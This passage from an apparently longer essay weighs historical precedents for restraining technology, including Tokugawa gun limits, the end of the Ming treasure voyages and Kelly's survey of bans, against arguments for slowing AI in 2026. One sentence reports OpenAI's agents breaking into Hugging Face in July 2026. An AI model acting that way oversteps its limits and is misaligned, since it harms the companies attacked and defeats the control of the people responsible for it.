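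Public aversion could change much faster than the other two. In August 2026 Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an article against a pause, described a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw the construction of more AI computing power in the United States. The bill may be far from becoming law, but it is hard to imagine two well-known members of Congress proposing such a bill in 2022.

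### Grace's argument that restraint is ordinary

Four months after Maas, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the same sense of inevitability in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people worried about AI seemed to regard slowing it as radical and unheard-of. She thought slowing technology was commonplace, and listed valuable technologies that people had held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. The list also includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

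Neither Japan nor Ming China is on the list. Grace's closest example to a pre-modern case is penicillin. For thousands of years people noticed that mould could stop infections, but did little with the observation. Alexander Fleming noticed it again in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. This was neglect, since nobody decided to go without antibiotics. Grace uses the case to show that economic forces influence inventors less than people assume.

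Grace's list and Maas's are not independent evidence, because she credits his spreadsheet as one of her inspirations. But hers adds an example much closer to the AI problem than Japan is. Competing countries have mostly refused to alter human genes in embryos, without any explicit agreement, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. The comparison is imperfect because edited children would take about twenty years to grow up and join the workforce. A government that holds back therefore loses nothing this year or next, whereas AI companies expect an advantage within months.

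Grace also doubted that AI is an arms race in the usual sense. In her simple version of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other, for a net gain of nine. If both build, each loses one, which is still better than losing ten by not building. So each player should build, whatever the other does.

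She then supposed that if either or both players build, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each loses ten units. Now a lone builder can expect to lose one unit, and two builders can expect to lose six each. A player who holds back while the other builds still loses ten. Each player therefore does best by doing whatever the other does.

Her payoffs also show where the switch comes. Let *p* be the chance that building ends in disaster.

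- If the other player holds back, building brings −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is 9 − 20*p*. Holding back brings 0, so building is worse once *p* is above 0.45.
- If the other player builds, building brings −1 − 10*p* and holding back brings −10. Building is worse only once *p* is above 0.9.

If the chance of extinction is below 45 per cent, both players race, and if it is above 90 per cent, neither should build. In between, an agreement to hold back can last as long as each player trusts the other to keep it. Grace says she made up the payoffs, and they matter a lot. The typical machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, and on these payoffs would race. If the loss from extinction is far more than ten times the cost of building, as Grace thinks, the thresholds fall and the same researcher might not race.

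The game counters the claim that rivals can never hold back. But it shows them holding back only if they trust each other, or if inspections are good enough to replace that trust.

Grace also replied to people who say that bans only postpone a technology, a view that the writer Kevin Kelly based on a count of past bans. She accepted that a huge effort might delay AI by only a couple of years. But she argued that an extra year for eight billion people would be worth having even if only a tiny fraction of them used it to make AI safer. Public opinion and relations between governments could also change in that time.

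### Regulation as a precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want much more than a delay. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like current methods. A page of the book's online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, uses only modern precedents. Private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States also strictly regulates new drugs, housing construction, childcare and pest control, and every state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam.

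The two men think much of this regulation is excessive. They say that America's drug regulator, by delaying medicines, kills far more people than it saves. This makes their argument stronger, because many people who doubt that governments can slow AI also complain that governments have held back nuclear power and housebuilding, and it is hard to believe both.

But most of their examples show one government slowing something inside its own borders. San Francisco can refuse housing permits while Texas builds without putting anyone in San Francisco in danger. Uranium enrichment is a better precedent because much international effort goes into limiting it, although governments that wanted enriched uranium for themselves kept it.

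Yudkowsky and Soares also propose something narrower than a general ban on AI. People would keep today's chatbots, and governments would check that nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable systems. They think the main obstacle is that people don't yet believe the danger is real. If they are right, the weak public aversion to AI that Maas noted in 2022 matters more than any other difference he noted between AI and the historical cases.

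In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker proposes a treaty and cites precedents only to show that its measures are "not totally unprecedented", without claiming that they would be easy. The historical cases do support this more modest claim.

### Do pre-modern societies count as evidence?

Maas's 2026 essay *No True Scotland* helps answer people who would dismiss Japan and Ming China on the ground that nothing from before the industrial age can tell us about AI. Maas criticises this kind of dismissal, and his title plays on the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a generalisation by declaring that the counterexamples aren't real examples. He writes about societies whose technology developed along unexpected lines, such as Cahokia in North America, which built a complex hierarchy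 without writing. He considers five criteria that people might use to decide which societies were properly "technological", and rejects each of them. He doesn't discuss Japan's guns or the treasure voyages, but his argument applies to them.

The first is the familiar picture of a civilisation, with monuments, roads and a standing army. Maas objects that this is circular, because if a society counts only when it has certain technologies, every society that counts will have them by definition. The picture also leaves out the small farming communities of Neolithic Britain, who built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in volume to the pyramids of Giza. He is right, though Tokugawa Japan and Ming China would easily pass this test.

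They would also pass the second test, which requires great and lasting art. Maas points out that this test favors durable materials. In the second century, the Kushan rulers of what is now Peshawar built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, which lightning eventually burned down completely. The under-recording argument applies here too, and it is stronger because archaeologists know how poorly wood survives and can allow for it.

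A third criterion would admit only societies that served their people's welfare and freedom. The Tokugawa shogunate might fail it. But Maas argues that historians of technology can't ignore oppressive societies. This seems clearly right, since whether we would want to live under the shogun has no bearing on whether his gun controls worked.

Fourth, one might count only societies that survived and withstood shocks better than their neighbours. Maas replies that states with advanced technology sometimes fell to peoples without it, as in the collapse of the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean, and that picking the survivors biases the sample. The bias would be serious for the present argument, because the test would exclude any society that failed because it had given up a technology.

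He takes the fifth criterion, the "take-off" account, most seriously. It counts earlier societies only to the extent that they helped start the industrial revolution. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner gave a respectable version of it, arguing that technical change before capitalism looks more accidental because no "economic force field" guided it.

Maas has two main replies. One is that history is more continuous than this suggests. Farming societies before 1800 were inventive, and where change came slowly it may be easier to isolate the effects of a single invention. The other is that scholars disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so it is unclear which societies the criterion excludes. If coal caused it, hardly any earlier technology choices outside mining mattered. If printing or a culture of improvement caused it, a different set of societies becomes relevant.

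The second reply works against anyone who wants to list which societies count as evidence. But it doesn't answer Heilbroner's main point, because we don't need to know what started industrial capitalism to see that its competitive pressures exist now. A modern company that declines to use a profitable machine can lose its business to one that uses it. A Japanese lord in 1700 faced little pressure of that kind over guns, and the shogun faced none from abroad. The first reply doesn't remove this difference either. Slow change may make an old case easier to study, but the speed of AI is one reason people think it will be hard to restrain.

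So Maas shows that pre-modern cases belong in the evidence, but not that they should count as much as modern ones. He accepts that we can learn more from recent societies that resemble our own, and says that his rule covers only which cases to include, while how much weight to give them is a separate question.

### A worked example of how much Japan proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to settle it. To compare two theories, you multiply the odds you gave them beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first theory is true divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help you choose between them.

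Three theories about restraint on useful technologies are that it has a fair chance of working in many kinds of society, that it works only in closed, unified states, and that no useful technology is ever given up. The second theory adds a scope condition, a circumstance that must hold for a pattern to appear. Japan was closed and unified by the usual account, so its restraint is equally likely under the first two theories, say 30 per cent under each. Under the third, the probability should be zero, but we can allow 1 per cent in case the historians have made a mistake.

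The starting probabilities in the table below are invented. The last column uses the corrected history, in which Japan only cut back on guns. That history is much easier to reconcile with the third theory, so in that column the probability of the evidence under that theory rises from 1 to 15 per cent.

| Theory | Before hearing about Japan | If Japan gave up guns | If Japan only cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
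| Restraint works generally | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| It works only in closed, unified states | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| No useful technology is ever given up | 40% | 2% | 25% |

As an existence proof, Perrin's version of events almost rules out the third theory, with a likelihood ratio of 30 to 1 against it. The probability it loses is shared between the other two theories, which rise by the same factor. The theory that restraint works generally rises from 20 to 33 per cent, which a reader could easily take as support for slowing AI, but its rival is still twice as likely. On the corrected history, the ratio against the third theory is only 2 to 1, and that theory keeps a quarter of the probability.

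To favour the general theory over the restricted one, we need examples of restraint among rivals who trade with each other and could cheat. Suppose such an example has a 30 per cent probability if restraint works generally and 5 per cent if it needs a closed, unified state. The likelihood ratio is 6, so one example would raise the odds for the general theory from 1 to 2 to 3 to 1. The refusal to edit human embryos might be evidence of this kind, and so might some of the abandoned nuclear programmes. These cases matter much more to the argument than Japan does, although each has rival explanations. For example, restraint may work only where there is little money to lose.

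### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

People who called for slower AI development in 2026 mostly did not cite the old cases. The largest call was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that its signatories included senior executives. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) if that became necessary. The full text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, mentions no historical case, old or modern.

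The statement is only a few sentences long, so its omission of history proves nothing by itself. But its reasoning doesn't depend on precedent. The signatories say that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. Someone who believes this will be more interested in how to build those tools than in whether a shogun once restricted guns without them.

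Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. His precedent for the evaluators was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to The New Indian Express, his model for limiting how fast AI systems may improve their successors was SALT, the American-Soviet talks of the 1970s that capped missile numbers.

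The newspaper's columnist doubted the SALT comparison, because a satellite can count missiles but nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. As a counterexample, he cited the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. If AI treaties follow that pattern, governments will limit only what they can observe, and developers will be free to continue the rest.

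Amodei also says that pacing AI does not mean halting it, so renunciation is the wrong kind of precedent for his argument. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now because of what researchers could do with the time.

Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns to principles for legislation and to what Anthropic has done voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes its evidence of restraint within the industry. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This would be an example of restraint spreading among rivals, which the Japanese case doesn't provide.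 But the claim comes from one of the competitors, and adopting a rival's safety practice is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a lead.

By then, nuclear weapons were the usual comparison. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article of September 2026, counts more than fifty analogies for AI and finds that this one has prevailed. People on both sides of the argument over slowing AI use it. Free Beacon quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who wants an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and objects that four more countries have acquired the bomb since that treaty was ratified. It credits American promises of protection, more than the treaty, with keeping allies from acquiring the bomb.

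Maas and Free Beacon describe the same history, though Maas counts the programmes that governments abandoned and Free Beacon counts the bombs that governments built anyway. They disagree about what restrained the countries that stopped, and so about whether anything similar could restrain AI developers. The Tokugawa and Ming cases can't help settle this, because neither involved restraint among rivals. Maas includes Japan in his list, but neither side's argument depends on it.

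## The case that bans only postpone a technology

Maas and Grace collected cases of restraint to show that it happens. Some years earlier, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, had collected bans to see how long they last, and concluded that a ban only postpones a technology. If he is right, restricting AI can at most delay it.

### Kelly's survey

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, a February 2006 post on his blog The Technium, Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the previous thousand years. He counted only "an official injunction against a specific technology" by a culture, a religious group or a nation, not by individuals or small localities. He found about 40, which he thought very few for so long a period. Most lasted little longer than a technology normally took to become obsolete. Among the longest were Ming China's ban on exploration ships (three centuries),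 Italy's ban on silk reeling (two centuries) and Tokugawa Japan's ban on guns (one century).

Kelly then plotted the length of each ban against the year it began. Later bans were shorter, which he attributed to technology speeding up. A ban could last for centuries when machines took that long to go out of date, but machines now go out of date in a few years, so bans end sooner. He concluded that "prohibitions are in effect postponements" that can delay a particular version of a technology but can't stop the technology itself.

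Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, repeated the survey and used it against Bill Joy's call to relinquish dangerous technologies, including AI. He wrote that a moratorium was "exactly the wrong thing to do" because nobody can predict what an invention will do. A year after building the phonograph, Thomas Edison listed its possible uses and put recorded music at the end. When the first cars appeared, people worried that the engines would blow up. Traffic jams and long commutes appeared only when there were hundreds of thousands of cars. Kelly therefore wants people to start using a new technology early, watch it constantly, and find a better use for it when it does harm.

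### The bans on the list

Neither of Kelly's two most famous cases is the long ban he describes. No shogun issued a ban on guns. The Ming emperor who took the throne in 1424 ordered an end to the treasure voyages and to the building of ships for them, but his successor ordered another voyage in 1430. After that, the court stopped ordering them. The maritime prohibition lasted longer, but it covered private trade and still fell short of two centuries. Kelly also put the length of the Japanese ban at one century in the post and three in the book, although according to his notes the research behind both dates to 2004.

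The silk entry is hard to check, because Kelly doesn't say which law he means, and the post has silk "reeling" where the book has "spinning". Some Italian cities did pass severe laws about silk machinery. Bologna, for example, punished craftsmen who took the design of its silk mills elsewhere. If Kelly meant laws like this, the entry doesn't belong in a list of rejected technologies, because the laws protected a city's monopoly on a machine it was using.

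Pope Innocent II did ban the crossbow, in 1139. Kelly says the ban lasted fifty years, but he also quotes a historian of the weapon, David Bachrach, who found that it had no effect at all. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, an American radio series, describes it as a ban only on using crossbows against other Christians. According to the Fitzwilliam Museum's *The crossbow in battle*, Richard I of England used them to devastating effect against Muslims on crusade, and died of a crossbow wound himself in 1199. Soldiers kept using crossbows until they had guns. The rule therefore lasted Kelly's fifty years, but it kept people from using crossbows for almost none of that time.

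Two of Kelly's smaller examples come from single cities. He says the guild of scribes kept printing out of Paris for twenty years. But printers invited by two Sorbonne scholars set up there in 1470, only about five years after the first press in Italy, so the scribes can't have delayed it by much. In 1299 officials in Florence forbade bankers to keep accounts in Arabic numerals, while the rest of Italy adopted them. It isn't clear why either city should count as a nation rather than a small locality. Kelly also writes that English weavers "banned" wide looms during the Luddite rebellion, but the Luddites broke machines because they had no power to ban them.

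These mistakes weaken Kelly's argument more than the mistaken Japanese entry weakens Maas's essay. Maas wanted to show that restraint happens, and he had many other cases. Kelly's argument depends on how long bans lasted, and in two of his three longest cases no ban lasted nearly as long as he says.

### Why the chart slopes downwards

A more serious problem with the chart is that Kelly included only bans that had ended. A ban that began in 1600 could appear on the chart after lasting 300 years, but one that began in 1950 could appear only if it had ended within 56 years. The chart would therefore slope downwards even if every entry were correct and bans had not become less durable.

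An invented example shows how large the effect is. Suppose that every ban, in any century, has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, however old it is. The lengths of bans then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, with a mean of 100 years. If *m* is that mean and *T* is the number of years between the start of a ban and 2006, the bans that have already ended have an average length of

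*m* − *T* / (*e*^(*T*/*m*) − 1).

| Year the bans began | Share that had ended by 2006 | Average length of those that had ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 99.8% | 99 years |
| 1600 | 98% | 93 years |
| 1800 | 87% | 70 years |
| 1900 | 65% | 44 years |
| 1950 | 43% | 25 years |
| 1980 | 23% | 12 years |

A plot of the last column would show bans getting shorter and shorter, which a reader might well attribute to the pace of modern life. Ending the data in 2004, when Kelly did the research, changes the figures by less than a year.

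The usual remedy is to also count the bans still in force. Of 100 bans begun in 1950, 43 would have ended by 2006 after an average of 25 years, and 57 would still be running after 56 years. Together they would have been in force for about 4,300 years, which gives the correct rate of one ending per 100 years in force. Kelly could have done the same calculation with his own data if he had recorded the bans that hadn't ended.

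Kelly left out DDT, for example. The United States banned almost all use of the insecticide in 1972, as he mentions in the book. The ban was 34 years old when he posted the chart and is 54 years old now, and it still wouldn't qualify. The rule also excludes any permanent ban. If half of all bans were permanent, the chart would have half as many dots and the same slope. Kelly therefore can't use the chart to show that bans only postpone a technology, because he had removed every case that might have shown otherwise.

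The selection effect is small for bans that began before 1800, so a steep fall in their length between 1400 and 1800 would need another explanation. Apart from Japan and China, the early bans whose lengths Kelly gives are the crossbow (50 years), the Paris scribes (20 years) and Italian silk (200 years). These three cases are too few and too doubtful to show a trend, though Kelly may be right that bans grew shorter as technology changed faster.

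### What is left of the argument

Kelly has a stronger case when he says that a technology banned in one place often thrives in another, though later data weaken one of his examples. He wrote that nuclear power was growing by 2 per cent a year worldwide despite national bans, but the world's reactors produced about as much electricity in 2024 as in 2006. High costs probably contributed more to this stagnation than bans did, but the growth wasn't inevitable. Kelly also acknowledged one worldwide relinquishment that seemed to be working, the reduction of nuclear stockpiles from 65,000 warheads in 1986 to about 20,000.

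Governments can also undo any ban. Kelly's list of banned technologies includes mines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia. Anyone who proposes a permanent ban on some kind of AI has to expect later governments to reconsider it whenever they feel threatened.

His claim about versions needs qualifying. A ban that lasts until a machine is obsolete has stopped that machine completely. The ban is futile only if the successor brings the same danger, as guns did after crossbows. This is a fair warning about AI, where a rule against one model would soon be pointless if it allowed a more capable one. It is a reason to write rules about dangerous abilities, or the computing power used in training, rather than named products.

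Kelly's contrast between banning a technology and redirecting it is less convincing. His best example of redirection is again DDT, which did great harm as a crop spray but saves lives when people spray it inside houses against malaria. Governments brought about much of that change by banning its use on crops. Kelly blames a treaty for phasing DDT out altogether, but the one he seems to mean, the Stockholm Convention of 2001, lets countries keep using it against disease-carrying insects.

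David Nye, a historian of technology, reviewed Kelly's book in American Scientist (2011). He thought the belief in inevitable progress was dangerous because people who hold it see little point in regulation. He asked how Kelly could explain periods when technology went backwards, "as when the Japanese briefly adopted the gun" and then gave it up for centuries. Kelly had already used the same episode to show that bans end, and neither man questioned whether it had happened.

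### Suleyman on containment

The best-known recent version of the argument is about AI and comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argues that technologies nearly always escape the people who make them and the governments that try to hold them back. He wants AI to be an exception. The excerpt that Rowe (2025) published in *FROM THE PAGE* for Penguin Random House defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage.

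His historical evidence overlaps with Kelly's, but he uses Japan and China differently. The summary in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* lists the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle as technologies that people tried to contain. It then cites the Tokugawa shogunate in the seventeenth century and the Qianlong emperor of China in the eighteenth as examples of a general resistance to outside technology. It concludes that none of these attempts worked in the long run.

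Suleyman's Japanese example is the country's seclusion rather than its guns, and his Chinese example is unrelated to the treasure voyages. In 1793, some 360 years after Zheng He's fleets last came home, Qianlong, an emperor of the next dynasty, turned away a British embassy that wanted more trade. He told George III that China had no need of British goods, although he collected European clocks. Because this was a decision about foreign trade, it is weak evidence about whether a government can restrict one dangerous technology.

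Suleyman also cites the Ottoman Empire's attempt to keep out printing in Arabic script. In a 2017 article, the historian Kathryn Schwartz found no good evidence that two sultans banned printing on pain of death in 1485 and 1515, as is usually claimed. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s. But Muslims there did not print books in Ottoman Turkish until the sultan gave Ibrahim Müteferrika permission in 1727, and such books became common only in the nineteenth century. As with Japan's guns, writers have described a long period of slight use as a ban.

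If we do call it containment, it failed only after about 240 years, counting from the supposed ban of 1485 to the permission of 1727. The Tokugawa limits on foreign contact lasted for more than two centuries. Suleyman's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the words "in the long run". Someone who hoped to delay a technology for ten years would count both cases as successes.

A reviewer in Raspberry Pi Official Magazine also pointed out that Suleyman uses "containment" in two senses. He judges past containment by whether it got rid of a technology completely, so it always fails, but the containment he proposes is something closer to regulation. The reviewer argued that regulation has often worked, slowly and imperfectly, on things like cars, guns and electrical wiring. Tokugawa gun policy, with its licences and supervised gunmakers, is a good example of this milder containment, and for most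 of the period it gave the shogunate the order it wanted. Suleyman discusses Japan's seclusion instead, though the gun policy would have supported his own proposals.

Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, made the historical claim even more strongly. Every "foundational technology", he wrote, becomes cheaper and easier to use and spreads widely. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and, fifty years later, around 1,000. Carl Benz sold only 69 cars in his first eight years, and the world now has more than two billion internal combustion engines. But people call a technology foundational because it spread, so Suleyman's category leaves out technologies that stayed rare, much as Kelly left out the bans that held. He does consider nuclear weapons, and calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception", since thousands of warheads remain and there have been many near-accidents.

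He makes clear in the same article that he doesn't want to stop AI. He writes that containment should keep the technology safe and leave people able to say no as a last resort. One of the ten steps in his book is to create choke points that slow development and buy time for regulators and for defences. So although he thinks containment has always failed in the end, he is asking for a postponement.

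Since then Suleyman has moved closer to the people who want a slower pace. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he called the debate about slowing down "responsible" and defended regulation, as Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reported. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, an Italian article, he does not rule out slowing the most advanced models when safety systems can't keep up. He also used "containment" in a new sense, to mean limiting what a running AI system can do by itself and which tools it can reach. The old cases don't show whether that will work, because crossbows and printing presses spread because people wanted them and couldn't act on their own.

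### Whether a postponement is enough

Many people who want AI slowed would be content with a postponement. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026) describes Amodei's aim as a slower pace that lets safeguards catch up. He expects AI to arrive, and his own company is building it, so saying that it will arrive anyway is no objection to his aim.

Kelly concedes most of this. He writes that our choices can slow a technology down, and compares its pressure to water that a dam may hold back for centuries but that will leak out some day. He says that some people, "such as the Amish", find delay useful enough. The Amish are Christian communities, mostly in the United States, that decide together which machines to allow, and after a hundred years they are still arguing about cars. As Kelly describes it, they first discuss what a new device might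 do to the community, then let a few families try it, watch how it affects those families and their neighbours, and take it away if they dislike the result.

While the Amish wait to adopt a new machine, they can watch everyone else use it. If every country put off a more powerful kind of AI, there would be no users to watch, and people would have to learn what they could from weaker systems. A worldwide pause would therefore be less useful than the Amish one, and less useful still if later models behave differently from today's.

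Kelly opposes moratoria mainly because people learn about a technology by using it. That is a good objection to banning AI altogether, but it is a weak objection to slowing the arrival of new models, because people would keep using the existing ones and have more time to find their faults. Kelly also worries that technologies able to copy and improve themselves will move too fast for the constant testing he recommends, so his own principles give him some reason to want them slower.

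Delaying a technology can lead to deaths, as Grace's example of the blocked strep A vaccines shows. About 62 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose, unrealistically, that advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million deaths, or about 0.75 per cent of the people alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent fewer deaths, a smaller reduction in that chance would be enough. This estimate leaves out every benefit of AI except longer life, as well as future generations, who would have the most to lose from extinction.

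The value of a delay therefore depends a good deal on how people use it. If researchers learned to detect dangerous behaviour during a year's pause, it would probably be worthwhile. But if they learned nothing while companies stockpiled chips for a sudden jump at the end, everyone might be worse off. Kelly similarly says that bans meant to protect jobs often made the eventual change harder.

His argument is more of a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want superintelligence stopped until someone knows how to build it safely, however long that takes. If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, the invented figure used above, it has a 98 per cent chance of lasting two years, a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

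## The case that societies which renounce technology fall behind

Kevin Kelly thought bans on technology were mostly futile. Other opponents of slowing AI make a more worrying claim, that restraint does hold back the society that practises it and lets its rivals overtake it. Their usual example is Ming China.

### Ming China as a warning

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 33,000 people signed it, and almost 70 per cent of Americans polled that April supported such a pause. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded on its website HumanProgress with a story about Ming China.

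In this account, China led the world in technology under the Song dynasty, in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. It had gunpowder, movable type and the compass, and it traded across the Indian Ocean. Then the Mongols conquered it. The Ming, who drove them out in 1368, blamed the Song's open and disorderly society for the disaster and put stability above everything. They told each rank what to wear, made examination candidates repeat Confucian doctrine, restricted private trade at sea and burned Zheng He's fleet. Europeans kept building ships and trading, and the British later used their navy to humiliate China in the Opium Wars. The article warns that delays from an AI pause "could set the United States back for decades".

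The story came up again in 2026. According to *The Ming Mistake*, a blog post by an eye surgeon who writes as thelasikdoc, David Sacks told it on his podcast. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's chief adviser on AI until that year. The surgeon uses the story to argue against a bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, with prison terms of up to twenty years. It would also direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the surgeon doubts that China would sign one. He says a ban on American companies alone would only determine who builds superintelligence.

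The surgeon is more careful than HumanProgress. He accepts that China's economy stayed large for centuries and that historians disagree about how much the sea bans explain. He adds an example from his own work. IBM scientists developed the laser technique behind modern eye surgery in 1981, but American regulators did not approve it until 1995, years after Canadians and Europeans had it. The example gives his case little support, because the United States still became the world's largest market for the surgery. He attributes this to American money, and fears that AI investors would take theirs abroad.

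Most American warnings about falling behind China don't mention Ming China. Sacks gave one such warning in January, while he was still at the White House, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. The warning is older than the present boom. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Companies that don't want regulation have a motive for saying this, though they could still be right. But Congress has passed no broad AI law since 2018, and China has gained on the United States anyway. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepts that the gap is closing but denies that regulation is the reason. If he is correct, a country can lose its lead even if it doesn't restrict technology.

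Chinese schools teach a similar lesson. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, describes a compulsory part of the history course which teaches that the late Qing, the dynasty after the Ming, closed the country to outsiders, missed the industrial revolution and lost to the Europeans and the Japanese. The moral is a line that Mao adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten". In this version, the fatal mistake comes some four hundred years after the treasure voyages. Officials in both countries have therefore learned to fear that theirs will be the one that holds back.

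### Did ending the voyages ruin China?

The Ming case counts against an AI pause only if the court banned a technology, the ban stopped Chinese seafaring, the loss of seafaring made Chinese technology stagnate, and that stagnation explains the defeats of the nineteenth century. An AI pause must also resemble what the Ming did.

The Ming court cancelled a state programme but did not ban a technology, and private merchants kept sailing. HumanProgress merges the cancellation with the older maritime prohibition and adds the unsupported claim that the fleet was burned. China's loss was real, but much smaller than it would have to be to support this account.

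The article also quotes the writer Harold B. Jones, whose view counts against its argument. Jones thought that a futurist in the early fifteenth century would have bet on China as the country with the best prospects. By then the Ming had ruled for more than thirty years, and the dress code and the maritime prohibition dated from the first Ming emperor, who died in 1398. If China still looked like the best bet, these policies can't have done much damage yet. The Song had also used Confucian examinations, in the period whose inventions the article admires.

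The claim about stagnation is part of a long debate over what historians call the Great Divergence, in which western Europe became much richer and more powerful than China. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), compared England with the lower Yangzi, China's richest region, and found that ordinary people lived about equally well in both until the second half of the eighteenth century. He thought England pulled ahead because its coal was conveniently located and its American colonies supplied cotton, sugar and timber it would otherwise have needed land to produce.

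Other economic historians think Pomeranz put the date too late. In a 2018 article, Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated Chinese output per person from 980 to 1850. By their figures, China as a whole had fallen behind Italy by 1300, although the lower Yangzi may still have kept up with the richest parts of Europe. By 1750 even the lower Yangzi was well behind. The end of Zheng He's last voyage in 1433 is not a turning point in either account. By the 2018 figures for the whole country, China had lost its lead more than a century earlier, and by Pomeranz's account it kept level with Europe for three centuries afterwards.

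The question of why modern science arose in Europe and not in China is called the Needham question, after the historian of science Joseph Needham. Scholars who study it have also mostly pointed to causes other than the loss of the Ming fleets. Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* describes two of their answers. The economist Justin Yifu Lin blames the examination system for diverting talented people from science. Wu Guosheng, a historian of science, thinks China had excellent practical techniques but no tradition of pursuing knowledge for its own sake. Lin's answer supports part of what HumanProgress says about Ming education, but not what it says about ships.

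A better argument for blaming the end of the voyages is that, if American colonies helped England to industrialise, a China that had kept its ocean fleets might have acquired colonies of its own. This is possible, but Zheng He's fleets kept to known routes, and nothing suggests that an eighth voyage would have looked for an unknown continent. The geographer Jared Diamond popularised a related argument about political unity. When one emperor lost interest in ocean voyages, China had no other ruler to pay for them, whereas Columbus could take his plan to Spain after Portugal turned it down. Sacks's version seems to rest on this idea. It is a reasonable worry about any single authority over AI, but it would apply just as much if that authority chose to race ahead recklessly.

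Stagnation in the fifteenth century is also a poor explanation for China's defeat in the nineteenth, because Chinese armies kept up with European ones for most of the period between. Ming coastal fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese gunsmiths copied the Portuguese cannon. In 1662 an army loyal to the fallen Ming took the main Dutch fort on Taiwan, and in the 1680s the Qing forced the Russians out of a fort on the Amur river. Tonio Andrade, who tells this history in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), dates the serious gap to the long peace between about 1760 and 1839, when the Qing fought few dangerous enemies and European armies and navies changed quickly. A fleet of wooden treasure ships wouldn't have stopped the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that was barely a year old when it reached China and became Britain's most famous ship in the first Opium War.

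A six-month pause in AI development would be far shorter than Ming China's withdrawal from ocean voyages, which ended 407 years before the main British force arrived in 1840. Even if AI develops a hundred times as fast as ships did in the fifteenth century, six months would correspond to only fifty years, and fifty years after the last voyage no European ship had yet sailed around Africa to Asia. The 2023 letter proposing the pause also left people free to use every existing model, and it addressed all AI companies, not just those of one country. Sanders's bill is closer to the Ming case in duration because it would be permanent.

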